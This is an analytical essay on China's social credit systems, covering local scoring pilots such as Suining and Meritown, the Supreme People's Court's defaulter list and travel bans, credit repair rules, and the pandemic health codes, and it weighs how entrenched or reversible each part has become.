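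City scoring schemes come closest to the popular idea of social credit, but they are rare. By 2018, 43 cities had launched social credit pilots, but most local systems only shared data between offices and kept lists of good and bad examples. Liu and Rona-Tas count 19 cities, out of about 330, that combine behaviour records with rewards and punishments. Local staff report what they see, clerks copy entries from other offices, and points come from a fixed table, so the schemes need no machine learning. MERICS found that even the government's model cities often relied on Excel sheets and the messaging app WeChat.

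### Suining's 29 acts

Suining is a county in the rich coastal province of Jiangsu, but in 2007 it had the lowest output per head of the province's 52 county-level districts. Its leaders partly blamed the inhabitants. Knight's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Trust is good, control is better* (2025), quotes a 2009 book in which the county's party committee described local people as "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". The committee hoped that a credit system would improve their morals and so attract investors.

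The committee began consulting the public in the summer of 2008. Officials went door to door, held meetings in five places, collected 5,000 questionnaires and revised their draft 19 times. They approved the final rules in September 2009, and a software company from Shenzhen reportedly set up the system for 800,000 yuan (about $110,000).

Every resident started with 1,000 points. The rules listed 29 acts that would raise or lower the score by between 10 and 100 points, including these deductions:

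| Points lost | Acts |
|---|---|
| 35 | Breaking the one-child policy, counterfeiting, clashing with urban management officers |
| 50 | Offences against family morality, theft, traffic violations |
| 100 | Spreading misinformation, libel |

Each quarter the county would turn the totals into grades, from A for more than 970 points down to D for fewer than 600. It intended to use the grades when issuing licences, awarding contracts and granting welfare.

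A single loss of 35 points was therefore enough to drop a resident from the top grade. No act lost a resident more points than misinformation or libel. A resident with no other entries would have fallen to grade D after five false statements, but only after nine thefts. Whether this penalized dissent depends on what officials counted as false. Spreading a rumour about a neighbour's restaurant is not voice in Hirschman's sense, but accusing an official of taking bribes is, and the official may well deny it. The county already thought its residents too litigious, which made it a poor judge of the difference.

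Residents received a score without signing up, so they could have left the scheme only by moving away. A low grade would have hurt some residents more than others. A family on welfare could have lost part of its income, while a shopkeeper who never bid for county contracts might hardly have noticed.

The county began collecting data in January 2010. It had planned to publish the first results after three months but published them early, in mid-March, hoping more people would take part. Officials listed 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, with the names, addresses and scores of the people concerned, online and on the front page of the local newspaper, *Suining Today*. The bad acts included unpaid taxes, driving through red lights and having a second child.

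Suining's officials were proud of the scheme and gave exclusive interviews to *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper known for its investigations. Its reporters wrote a scathing article, and journalists and academics around the country joined the criticism. Some compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that the Japanese army issued in occupied China. Others objected to the intrusion and noted that few people in the county seemed to have heard of the system, despite the 5,000 questionnaires. The county's propaganda department wrote to the newspaper in protest, and the county government published a 10,000-word defence titled *Who Will Listen to Suining?*, which disappeared a few days later. By April officials had stopped giving interviews.

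Knight found that Suining then reformed the scheme and kept it running, though English-language accounts usually say the county closed it. Officials dropped the deductions for a handful of acts and kept the press from learning which ones. The secrecy probably mattered more than the changes, because it let the county avoid criticism without punishing critics. Journalists had been able to attack the scheme because the county had published its rules and results. After the reform, outsiders could no longer tell whether the 100-point deduction for misinformation still applied.

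The scandal did not stop the wider programme. Knight points out that when a policy is tested locally, the county can take the blame while the provincial and central governments go on developing it. The State Council's 2014 outline reused much of the language and structure of Jiangsu's early documents, and in 2015 the province encouraged its counties to build their own systems. A later scheme for farmers, covering Suining, labelled 565 people trustworthy and 38 untrustworthy. The 565 got access to a shared credit line of 1.8 million yuan, free health checks and cheaper haircuts. Knight could not establish whether the 38 lost anything.

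### Meritown's 389 rules

Suining's scheme ran in its original form for only a few months, too short a time to show how a score affects a city in the long run. Liu and Rona-Tas studied a longer-lasting scheme in a northeastern Chinese city of a million people, which they call Meritown to protect its identity. Officials consider the scheme a national model, and it covers more kinds of behaviour than any other in China. They analysed its 2019 regulation and 45 other policy documents, and drew on fieldwork between 2019 and 2022 that included more than 100 interviews.

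Meritown gives every adult a score linked to their national identity number. The score starts at 1,000 points, which is grade A on a scale of eight grades from AAA to D. Of the 389 rules, 124 add points and 265 deduct them. The traffic police and banks supply some of the records, and village and neighbourhood committee staff report everyday matters such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents with an AAA grade get discounts on their heating bills, and the police monitor people with a D. Anyone can appeal against a score online.

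To see how the points add up, suppose a public school teacher breaks the rules by tutoring pupils privately for pay, and later goes out without a mask during the pandemic. The teacher then volunteers for 50 hours, at 2 points for every 10 hours, and helps with the city's disease control work.

| Event | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 1,000 |
| Private tutoring | −20 | 980 |
| No mask | −10 | 970 |
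| 50 hours of volunteering | +10 | 980 |
| Disease control work | +100 | 1,080 |

Without the disease control work, the teacher would have needed another 100 hours of volunteering to get back to 1,000. The point values reflect the city's priorities at the time. Officials added rewards for volunteering to support a campaign, and later added rules on masks and disease control during the pandemic. The system also lets very different acts cancel each other out. Volunteering for 300 hours earns 50 points, and abusing a family member loses 50 points. A court would consider intent and circumstances, which the table of points leaves out.

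The regulation lists 71 severe acts that lower a person's grade immediately, even if they have many points. An AAA resident convicted of drunk driving becomes a B, and the teacher's grade would drop despite the 1,080 points if they committed any of these acts. Of the 71 acts, 83 per cent already carried a legal penalty as crimes or breaches of regulations. But political acts form the largest group, a quarter of the total, and 67 per cent of them, or roughly 12 acts, involve petitioning the local government.

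Petitioning is legal in China, but local governments often try to discourage it. People use it to complain to the authorities about matters such as land seizures, unpaid wages and corrupt officials. Meritown's rules therefore penalize dissent, and they may keep the city from hearing about ordinary problems such as a leaking sewer. The study counted only the rules, so it does not show how many petitioners actually lost a grade.

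Other local governments besides Meritown do this. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, counts at least ten that have written penalties for petitioners or protesters into their social credit rules.

Residents of Meritown cannot close their accounts. They can usually leave the score behind by moving to another city, because cities use different criteria and few have agreed to convert each other's points. But moving means giving up a job and a home, and a family's household registration, the official record of where it belongs, often determines which public schools and services it can use. For most residents, moving would therefore be far harder than losing a heating discount, so putting up with the score is easier.

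People who work for the government have less choice still. The regulation covers them in more detail than it covers ordinary citizens, and penalises even card games at work and a bad attitude towards clients. Public servants must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 they can earn them only by volunteering. They also have many more chances to collect points. Rural residents do worst, with 28 per cent of the penalties and 6 per cent of the rewards aimed at them, while urban residents are the target of 12 per cent of the penalties and 48 per cent of the rewards.

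A government decision created the promotion rule, and another could abolish it, so the rule does not necessarily entrench the system, even though officials' careers now depend on it. Liu's fieldwork also suggests that the score became less useful as the city tried to extend it. Liu's dissertation, *Governing Everything*, describes agencies under pressure to produce evidence of good government that gathered data only on certain groups and for certain purposes. The announcement of a talk by Liu at the University of Michigan's Lieberthal-Rogel Center for Chinese Studies describes the data as "selectively collected and routinely fabricated". In *Metricocracy*, Liu (2025) attributes the problem to a bureaucracy that wanted more data than it could collect.

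Banks and employers gain little from scores that neighbourhood staff have partly invented, so fabrication makes lock-in less likely. Petitioners don't get the same protection, because one recorded petition is enough for the penalty to apply, and a city that collects data selectively can choose to collect it on people who complain.

### Three days in Suzhou

Suzhou, a city of about 10 million people also in Jiangsu, has tried two scoring schemes. The first, Osmanthus Points, was one of China's earliest and best known. It scores residents out of 200 on factors such as their social security payments and entries on official lists, and originally counted blood donations and volunteering too. Residents with enough points can borrow library books without a deposit and get discounts on bus rides and admission to tourist sites. Planned links with the ride-hailing company DiDi and with video game platforms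 never went ahead.

The second scheme, a "civility code", started on 3 September 2020. The city added it to an app that residents already used to show their pandemic health codes, as AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system, but it was too Orwellian* (2020) describes. Users began with 1,000 points, lost some for traffic violations and gained some for volunteering. The city planned to add measures of how people sorted their rubbish and behaved at meals, and to build a "personal portrait" of each resident.

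Suzhou publicised its "civility code" on a Friday, and Weibo users called the idea suffocating and pointless. By Sunday the city said that the system was still under development and that nobody would have to join, although two days earlier it had been on trial with 5,000 people in one district. In an interview for Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on ‘Civility Code’ for Monitoring Residents*, Liu Weiwen, deputy director of the city office in charge, spoke of "slight misunderstandings" and promised to introduce the code once it was ready.

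Officials disagreed about what a low score would do. Liu Weiwen said that it would not affect citizens and that the purpose was to treat people with high scores well. The police department wrote on WeChat that the score could be a "reference" for future warnings or punishments. Ding Jinkun, a lawyer in Shanghai, asked why the city would go to such trouble if a low score had no consequences. This is a good question, because a government that only wanted to thank volunteers would not need to record traffic offences in the same account.

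People could stay out of the civility code without consequence during its three days, but staying out of the app was harder. Registration for the app was supposedly voluntary, yet one parent wrote on Weibo that the kindergarten would not hand over the children without a code from it. An optional score inside an app that people need can gradually become compulsory as schools, offices and shops start to ask for it. A Weibo user predicted that things officials first "encouraged" would end up mandatory. A woman surnamed Mao told Sixth Tone that she feared abuses of power but thought such apps "all get you eventually", and that she would probably register for convenience, as she had with WeChat and the payment app Alipay.

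Mao's prediction would come true if enough institutions began to ask for the code. In September 2020 almost none did, which seems to be the main reason the city could back down so easily. No office had written the score into its procedures, only 5,000 people had registered, and no official lost much by waiting. Hardly any of the people complaining had joined, so few of them had a score to lose.

### Who joined, and who approved

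Other cities have run voluntary scores for years, but few residents have signed up. According to figures collected by MERICS, 210,059 people in Xiamen had activated an account, about 5 per cent of the population, compared with 1.5 per cent in Wuhu and 15 per cent in Hangzhou. Fewer still used their accounts regularly. Digital Asia Hub sent researchers to Xiamen and nearby Fuzhou, where scores run from 0 to 1,000 and only registered local residents can apply. Fuzhou gives everyone 500 points for signing up and awards the rest based on each person's record.

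These schemes are more like an airline's loyalty programme than like Meritown. A resident with legal charges can lose up to 150 points for each offence, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta, but the only consequence is missing out on rewards. Someone who never signs up goes without a library deposit waiver or a discount. Low participation is therefore good evidence that people could refuse, but weaker evidence that they disliked the idea, since many may have thought a bus discount wasn't worth applying for.

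Approval in surveys is much higher than participation. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed several regions and found strong approval of social credit, especially among older, wealthier, better educated and urban people. These groups also have the most to gain, at least if other cities distribute rewards as Meritown does. Respondents tended to see social credit as a way to obtain benefits and encourage honest dealing more than as a threat to privacy.

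People can approve of a social credit system without knowing how it is used. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested whether learning about its uses affects support. In 2019 they recruited 750 students at three elite universities in eastern, northern and western China and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read about social credit being used to punish a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another read about its use against a citizen who had criticised the government, a third read about both, and the fourth read about neither.

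Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the punishment of the critic lowered it by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points, while learning about the drunk driver did not raise it. Support fell further among students who got their information about social credit only from state media. The researchers suggest that the news shocked these students more.

State media had given them little warning. The same researchers read 646 reports on social credit from China's three most important state outlets and found that 2.8 per cent had a negative tone. Only one sentence in one article mentioned possible political repression. In a separate online survey of 2,028 people, support was higher among those who had heard of social credit through state media, though they may already have trusted the government more.

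The experiment surveyed students at elite universities, who are not typical citizens, and measured their opinions minutes after they read a paragraph, so the effect may not last. Even after the bad news, support stayed well above the middle of the scale. But some students may have been reluctant to tell researchers in China that they objected to punishing critics of the government, so the true fall may have been larger.

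The results matter for reversal because the public pressure that stopped the civility code depended on people knowing about it. If a city takes points from petitioners, the people best placed to tell others about the penalty also have the most to lose by speaking again, so the penalty helps preserve the approval measured in surveys.

*Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,600 people in China that varied the media framing (Western or Chinese) and the behaviour the system monitored (financial or social). Both affected people's views, according to *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026), published by the University of Rhode Island, where three of the researchers work. This suggests that Chinese citizens distinguish between a system that pursues debtors and one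 that judges their private lives, as the critics of Suining did.

### Beijing limits the cities

The central government shares some of these doubts. MERICS reports that the government banned punishments for low scores and minor offences because it feared cities would go too far and provoke resistance. Between 2019 and 2020 the State Council issued several guidelines that narrowed the grounds for blacklisting. An agency may now call conduct "severely untrustworthy" only if it seriously breaches the law and also endangers health and safety, disrupts the market or violates a duty of national defence. The guidelines also set procedures for informing people and removing them from a list. In January 2021 a revised law on administrative penalties included a provision intended to make officials review machine-collected evidence.

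Under the ban, a city can refuse a discount to someone with a low score but cannot fine them or deny them a licence because of the score. It can still punish the underlying act under ordinary law. The ban would considerably affect a scheme like Suining's, since Suining planned to use its grades for licences and welfare.

Cities could still add new offences quickly during the pandemic. In Jiangsu alone, 24 cities and districts amended their social credit rules within a month in early 2020. Provincial instructions covered refusing to wear a mask, breaking quarantine and spreading rumours. In Anqing, one of the model cities, officials blacklisted a person for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance taking away a suspected patient. Chinese media criticised several such decisions as arbitrary. The State Council's guidance of December 2020 came after these cases, but it also confirmed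 that local authorities could write supplementary rules.

MERICS concludes that cities have either ended the points pilots that went beyond the law or made them voluntary. Knight's findings do not directly contradict this, but they suggest that it is too simple. Suining reformed its scheme without disclosing the changes, so an observer who looked only for published rules could easily have assumed that the county had ended it. Knight also counts five cities in Jiangsu that operate points systems, including Suzhou, whose Osmanthus Points no longer use the controversial "moral data" on blood donation.

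Meritown fits less well with the conclusion in MERICS's analysis that participation in municipal scores is "fully voluntary". Its 2019 regulation covered every adult and provided for police monitoring of people graded D. In 2020, the year of the State Council's strictest guidance, the city tightened the rules on promotion for public servants. The MERICS conclusion is probably right for the large cities with loyalty-style schemes, but wrong for at least Meritown, which other places were supposed to copy.

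Cities also had a reason to build scores apart from demand by residents or local offices. According to Knight, assessors from the national planning commission encouraged points systems when they ranked cities and chose some as examples for others. This encouragement works like a subsidy in Arthur's model, and it may explain why so many cities launched scores that few people used. If so, scores should fade once the encouragement stops, unless other institutions rely on them. They are more likely to survive where they are tied to something people need, as in Meritown's promotion rule.

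The databases behind the scores have grown much faster. By the end of 2020, Jiangsu's provincial credit centre held records on nearly 64 million citizens, and its information on individuals had grown 56-fold in five years, to 5.6 billion entries. Eleven provincial departments had queried the database 14.7 million times. Most of the entries may be worth little, since MERICS found that even model cities produced only one or two pieces of real credit data per person. Even so, the databases fit Pierson's conditions for increasing returns better than the scores do.

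In 2026 China still has no national social credit score. The remaining local points schemes are scattered, mostly voluntary and little used. A few other local systems have current rules that are hard to establish from outside, and the government keeps a large collection of files on individuals. The penalties that can stop someone from buying a plane ticket come from a different part of social credit, the blacklists, and mainly from the courts' list of people who have not paid what a judge ordered.

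## China's list of judgment defaulters

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, publishes a list of people and companies that have disobeyed a court judgment. It opened the list in October 2013 in response to an old complaint that people who won lawsuits often never received their money. A judge makes a finding, a clerk enters a name and identity number, and a ticket website refuses any customer whose number matches. The list contains no scores and doesn't need machine learning.

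### From an unpaid judgment to a refused ticket

If the loser of a lawsuit does not comply with the judgment, the winner can ask the court to enforce it. The court then sends the loser a notice that demands payment, requires a declaration of property and warns about the list. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court revised in 2017, there are six grounds for listing a debtor. The main one is refusing to pay despite being able to. The others are obstructing enforcement with forged evidence or threats, hiding assets, failing to declare property, breaking a ban on high spending, and abandoning a settlement without good reason. Being too poor to pay is not a ground, but a debtor who cannot pay can still be listed for failing to declare property.

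Everyone on the list also receives an order restricting their spending. They may not fly, take a soft sleeper or any seat on the fastest trains, stay in star-rated hotels, buy property, go on holiday or send their children to expensive private schools. They can still take a second-class seat on a slower high-speed train. If the debtor is a company, the order also covers its legal representative and the people who control it. A court can also issue a spending order to a debtor who is not on the list.

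Listing also closes off some jobs. Under the Company Law, people whom a court has listed over large overdue debts cannot serve as directors, supervisors or senior managers. The Civil Service Law excludes anyone under joint punishment from recruitment.

A court should remove a debtor from the list within three working days if the debtor pays in full or the creditor asks for removal in writing. Listings for obstruction, hidden assets and the other secondary grounds expire after two years, or after up to five in serious cases. A court should also remove a debtor if it has suspended enforcement and two further searches have found nothing to seize. The spending order is harder to end because it normally lasts until the debtor pays, provides security or gets the creditor's consent. A person can therefore be off the list and still be unable to board a plane.

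### One finding, many punishments

Under joint punishment, many agencies act against a person whom one agency has listed. In January 2016, 44 government and Party bodies signed a memorandum on judgment defaulters that set out 55 measures. The court sends its list to the other bodies, and each applies the measures in its own field. If a builder ignores a judgment for 30,000 yuan (about $4,000) owed to a supplier, the builder may lose a public contract, a bank loan and a seat on a company board. The court ruled only on the debt, and none of the other offices involved has looked at the debt or at the quality of the builder's work. If the court made a mistake, the other bodies act on that mistake too.

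In *The Social Credit System and China's Rule of Law* (2018), the legal scholar Marianne von Blomberg objected that joint punishment creates penalties parallel to those set by law, because someone who breaks trust in one department's field loses services in another's. China's criminal law allows the state to punish only as a statute provides. The objection is weaker for the travel ban than for most of the other measures, since the ban follows a judgment and rests on published court rules. It is much stronger when an agency with no connection to the debt withholds something it controls.

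The ban was soon in heavy use. Von Blomberg reports that 6.15 million citizens had been barred from buying plane tickets by early 2017. In October 2018 the court's president, Zhou Qiang, reported 14.63 million blocked plane tickets and 5.22 million blocked high-speed train tickets. The 2018 totals count refused purchases, so they may include the same person several times, and the 2017 figure probably does too.

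Joint punishment fits Pierson's conditions for increasing returns well. The courts bear the cost of the list, and each new agency only has to check identity numbers against it. Each agency that joins also gives creditors more reason to request a listing, because debtors are more likely to pay if they could lose access to flights, loans and directorships than if their names only appear on a website.

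The Company Law contains clearer evidence of entrenchment. Until July 2024 it disqualified anyone with large overdue debts from running a company. The revised law disqualifies only those whom a court has listed for such debts. This is kinder to debtors, but legislators would now have to amend a national statute if the Supreme People's Court abolished the list.

### Whether the bans help creditors

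The latest official figures are for 2025. *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026, roughly "Credit repair has no easy door"), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, reports 2.3398 million new listings and 2.6696 million removals through credit repair. Both figures count cases, so a person listed twice is counted twice. Removals exceeded new listings by about 330,000, a small number compared with the whole list. The Financial Times reported that 8.54 million people were on the list in December 2023, up from 5.7 million in early 2020.

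The list could trap people in debt by reducing what they earn. Suppose a sales agent owes 200,000 yuan, earns 15,000 a month and lives on 7,000. Paying the remaining 8,000 a month clears the debt in 25 months. If the travel ban slows the agent down, some clients leave and earnings fall to 11,000, only 4,000 a month is left and the debt takes 50 months. A factory worker with the same debt who never flies loses little from the ban and so has little reason to pay faster. A shop owner who has hidden 200,000 yuan in a relative's account can end the ban within days by paying. The ban works as intended only on the shop owner, so its effect depends on how many debtors are hiding money and how many are like the sales agent.

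The official evidence does not settle this. Zhou Qiang said in the same 2018 report that 3.22 million listed people had paid under the pressure of credit punishment. Some of them would have paid anyway, and the figure leaves out everyone who earned less because of the ban. A good study would compare debtors listed by some courts with similar debtors whom other courts did not list, but such research on Chinese debtors is scarce. The Swedish and American studies of credit records disagree about whether a bad mark makes people less likely to have a job, and the marks they studied did not bar anyone from flying.

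Judging by its guidance, the court knows about the problem but has dealt with only part of it. Since December 2019 courts have been able to give debtors one to three months' grace before listing them. They can also lift the travel ban for up to a month if the debtor has a serious illness in the family, a funeral, official duties or an important exam. Ordinary business trips do not qualify, although they are the trips most likely to bring in money for the creditor. Economic Daily attributes the recent surplus of removals to courts distinguishing more carefully between debtors who refuse to pay and those who can't.

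People who cannot pay have few legal ways to escape the debt itself. China has no national personal bankruptcy law, though the city of Shenzhen has had its own since 2021. A draft revision of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, which legislators reviewed for the second time in August 2026, would help individual shareholders who are jointly liable for a failed company's debts, according to *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (Zhang and Peng, 2026). They could keep some exempt property but would need the court's permission to go abroad. The draft would not help someone who borrowed to pay for a parent's operation.

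### Liu Hu and the wrong account number

In 2015 a court ordered the investigative journalist Liu Hu to pay about $1,350 after the subject of one of his articles sued him for defamation. In 2017 he was unable to book a flight through a travel app because he was on the court's list. Liu told Mara Hvistendahl, in an interview for Wired, that he had paid but had entered the wrong account number. He paid again but did not hear back from the judge, and months later he was still on the list. Australia's ABC reported instead that Liu had published an apology and paid, but had refused the court's demand for a further fee.

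On either account, the court's immediate reason for listing him was that it believed he had not complied with the judgment. Someone who owed a plumber $1,350 could have been barred from flying in the same way. But defamation suits give powerful people a way to turn criticism into a debt, and the list makes the consequences of that debt much more severe. Courts can also order an apology in these suits, and it is harder to establish whether someone has apologised properly than whether they have paid. Human Rights Watch described the case of a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, whom a court listed because it considered his written apology insincere.

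These cases are probably rare. The official totals do not separate defamation from other lawsuits, but most people on the list seem to be ordinary debtors, and a court can list critics only after ruling against them. Meritown's rules, by contrast, named petitioning as an offence. The list can still discourage criticism, because a reporter who knows what happened to Liu has to consider a travel ban as well as a fine.

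Debtors face no further penalty for objecting to their listing. The court has 15 days to review a request for correction, and a debtor who loses can go to the next higher court, but the bans stay in force in the meantime. Liu's experience suggests that the process is weakest when officials do not respond. He told Hvistendahl that almost nobody supervised the court staff who maintained the list.

### A limit on the kinds of punishment

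Soon after Beijing restricted the cities' scoring schemes, it began to limit joint punishment with a national list of permitted measures. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning agency, issues the list with the central bank. In an explanatory note to the 2025 edition, NDRC's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2025), it set out 14 measures in three classes:

| Who applies them | Effect | Examples |
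|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Take away rights or add duties | Bans on entering an industry, holding posts, high spending, leaving the country or continuing in education |
| Public bodies | Withhold favours or increase supervision | No public project funds, awards or preferential treatment, and closer inspection |
| Other organisations | Left to the organisation, within the law | Entry in commercial credit reports or ratings |

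Public bodies may not impose punishments that are not on the list. *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial from the business news service Yicai, says the March 2026 edition is meant to stop local governments and ministries from inventing or widening punishments, and to keep a single lapse from affecting someone for life. GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) also gives 14 kinds of measure for that edition, so the number did not grow between the two editions.

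The limit has two gaps. It exempts measures in laws, administrative regulations and policy documents of the Party's Central Committee or the State Council, so it restrains a county or a ministry but not the national leadership. It also restricts the kinds of punishment but not how much each one covers or how many people it applies to. "Restricting high spending" counts as one item but covers planes, fast trains, hotels and private schools, and agencies can apply it to any number of people if a rule supports it.

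### Repair without erasure

Credit repair is the Chinese procedure for lifting a negative record or marking it as corrected. The NDRC's new measures on it took effect on 1 April 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, a law firm's guide to them, sets out three levels of severity:

| Level | Typical record | Time on public display |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Very large fine, revoked licence, entry on a blacklist | 1 to 3 years |
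| General | Large fine, confiscated gains | 3 months to 1 year |
| Minor | Warning, small fine | Up to 3 months |

A company that has corrected the problem and met its obligations can apply for repair once the minimum period has passed. Once the maximum period has passed, the record comes down without an application. A company with a "general" record dated 1 May 2026 could therefore apply from 1 August, and the record would come down by 1 May 2027. The government's Credit China website must answer within 10 working days, or 20 in complex cases. A company that submits false documents gets a new record that stays up for three years, during which it cannot repair the old one.

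The measures do not let people clear every kind of bad credit record through Credit China. In Caixin's *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* (2026), Liu Xinhai criticised a popular video for mixing up public credit records, bank credit files, court defaults and ratings on internet platforms. People who confuse them may apply to the wrong office or fall for firms that sell fake repairs. A judgment defaulter has to deal with the court, and a borrower with a late card payment has to deal with the bank or the central bank's credit registry.

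Caixin's *The Economic Logic Behind China’s Credit Amnesty* (2025) describes a one-time relief that the central bank offered those borrowers. An overdue amount qualified if it was no more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), dated from between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2025, and was repaid in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. The limit applied to each overdue amount separately, so a borrower with five late payments of 9,000 yuan could clear all five, but a borrower with a single late payment of 11,000 yuan could not clear it. The relief forgave no debt and did not affect the court's list. It helped people who had recovered enough to pay but did little for those still short of money.

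Caixin describes the central bank as removing the records, but Economic Daily says the bank only stops displaying them. It says credit repair in general never deletes the history and only changes a record's status from "dishonest, not repaired" to "dishonest, repaired". The same article also says courts should delete the listings of defaulters who comply. Both statements can be true if the court removes the name from the public list while the government keeps the underlying record. China Justice Observer's *Rebuild Credit after Discipline?* (2023) similarly described an earlier trial version of the rules as repairing the information about the conduct without "whitewashing" it.

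Repair is supposed to end the punishments. Agencies must update their ratings and lift the related measures, and the platforms may no longer use or share a record they have taken down. That may be enough for someone who wants to buy a plane ticket, but a Chinese agency may keep the repaired record indefinitely, whereas an American credit bureau has to drop a late payment after seven years. If the rules changed, officials could start using the record again without collecting anything new.

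### More lists, and rewards

CCTV News's *企业失信怎么补救？* (2026) reports that 285,000 businesses in Beijing repaired their records with the city's market regulator in the first half of 2026. Some repairs are now automatic. For example, a firm that files its overdue annual report comes off the list of irregular businesses without applying.

Most tax offenders come off the public list by waiting. Liu Kaixiong's Xinhua report *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* (2026) gives the tax authority's figures for the first nine months of 2026. The authority stopped publishing the details of 12,028 offenders, of whom 1,219 had paid everything they owed, 1.355 billion yuan in total, and applied for early removal. The other 90 per cent presumably reached the end of their term. Early removals were up 31 per cent on the year before.

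Other agencies have made leaving slower. Under revised rules in force since 1 December 2026, the statistics bureau publishes the names of companies that seriously falsify data and keeps them public for one to three years, instead of one. Companies must also wait a year before applying for repair, up from six months, but the bureau no longer publishes personal details about company heads (Jiang, 2026, *统计严重失信企业信用管理办法新修 专家称夯实诚信市场导向*). Liu Junhai, a law professor at Renmin University, defended the longer wait, arguing that offenders should not profit from a violation and then quickly escape its consequences.

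The financial regulator opened a new blacklist on 1 October 2026. Entries last three years (Caixin, *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years*, 2026). According to Ni's *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成* (2026), the list covers people who obtain loans by fraud or licences by deceit or bribery, and institutions that lose their licence as a penalty. The regulator must first warn them and hear their reply, and they can apply to leave after a year. These safeguards are better than those Liu Hu described in 2017. But Lou Feipeng, a bank researcher whom Ni quotes, expects the list to constrain finance workers for their whole careers, which would mean that employers remember a listing long after the regulator removes it.

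In November 2026 the NDRC and the central bank added a national list of more than 200 rewards for 25 kinds of trustworthy people and organisations. Wei (2026), in *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署*, reports that government offices will process paperwork faster and carry out fewer inspections, while airlines, banks and internet companies will provide easier travel, financial services and membership benefits. Agencies will send the names of those who qualify to the national credit platform.

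Rewards could do more than punishments to make the system permanent, even though they seem harmless next to a travel ban and people without them lose only a perk. An airline that builds its customer benefits around the platform's data gains an interest in keeping the platform running. Its customers do too, and while nobody on the defaulter list would campaign to save the system, customers may well defend it if it gets them through the airport faster.

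### A system without its own law

China has not passed a national social credit law. The NDRC published a draft for comment in November 2022, and NPC Observer's legislation-tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still marked it as not enacted in January 2026. The legislature's 2026 plan schedules 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading, and names others for preparatory work, but the social credit bill is not among them (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2026). The plan allows for unscheduled bills, but the agenda for the August session did not include it either.

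Local legislatures have passed social credit regulations without a national law. The city of Chaoyang in Liaoning province, for example, adopted *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026) in June, and the province approved it in July. In March 2025, the Party leadership called for a system with uniform rules that covers every kind of person and organisation.

Leaving the system has become easier for people and companies that have paid what they owe. They now have clearer deadlines, some automatic removals and, for small bank debts, a one-time clearing of their records. Less has changed for those who cannot pay, who may come off the court's list but remain under an order restricting their spending. The penalties for each listed person do not seem to have grown much since 2016, so use of the system has not clearly made it harder for each person to leave.

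Reversal looks less likely than it did then. More agencies run lists, two national statutes rely on them, and airlines and banks are joining in by offering rewards. The easier exits may help the system last, because a company that can clear its record in a few months has little reason to campaign against the lists. Without a national social credit law, ministries are free to loosen or tighten their rules. The statistics bureau could triple its maximum term by revising its own rules, and a company on its list would have no such law to cite against the change.

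## China's pandemic health codes

From early 2020 until December 2022, most people in Chinese cities had to show a green code on their phone to enter a shop, an office or a railway station. A person with a red code might not be allowed to leave home, while a debtor on the court's list could still go out to buy groceries. More than 900 million people had used the codes by December 2021, and a year later the government dropped the checks within days.

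The codes first spread because they promised people more freedom. *Building a Panopticon Through Nodal Governance* (Chen, 2024) analysed 9,533 posts from three weeks of early 2020 on the social media site Weibo. Guards at gated housing estates were turning away tenants and migrant workers, often because homeowners demanded it, and some workers could not get back to their jobs. On 13 February the city of Hangzhou promised that no authority would reject anyone with a green code. Over 10 million people had applied by 17 February, but many guards still demanded other certificates as well as the code.

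### From phone records to a colour

Hangzhou set up a task force on 6 February 2020 and launched its health code on 11 February, using technology from Alibaba. All 31 provincial-level governments had adopted codes within 39 days, according to Xiaohan Zhang's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (2022). Hangzhou residents registered through WeChat or Alipay, where they gave their name and national identity number and answered questions about symptoms and recent travel. The city's system combined the answers with test results, lists of patients and their contacts, train and flight records, and phone locations from the three state telecoms companies. It could also query a database of credit information, which has no obvious connection with infection.

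A green code allowed free movement, a yellow one meant seven days of quarantine, and a red one meant fourteen. National standards from April 2020 set common data formats but left each region to decide what counted as a risk. They also made the regions responsible for handling complaints about those decisions, as TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) explains.

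The rules that became public were fixed conditions, which do not need machine learning. In January 2022, shortly before the Winter Olympics, Beijing added a rule overnight that anyone who had bought medicine for a fever, cough or dry throat had to take a virus test before their code would return to green. Teng (2022) reported for the news agency AFP that thousands of people learned of the rule when guards stopped them at offices and shopping malls.

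The travel code, a separate national system, used phone signals to show where someone had been in the previous 14 days, later cut to seven. People needed its green arrow to travel between provinces. Yu (2022), in *Living in the era of codes*, retells a story from WeChat about a flight to Lhasa that storms diverted to Chengdu, then a high-risk area. The captain advised passengers to keep their phones off on the ground so that the system would have no record of the stop. The story may not be true, but the advice made sense because the system could track only phones.

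### Changing a colour by hand

Staff could override an automatically assigned health code. *Red, Yellow, Green* (Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, 2023) describes this from experience in Shenzhen and Changsha. Tao arrived in Changsha in July 2022, took the two tests required of visitors and still had a yellow code on the fifth day. Helpline staff insisted on a third test because the complaint form had spaces for three results. That test was negative, but the code stayed yellow until Tao called again and a member of staff turned it green manually.

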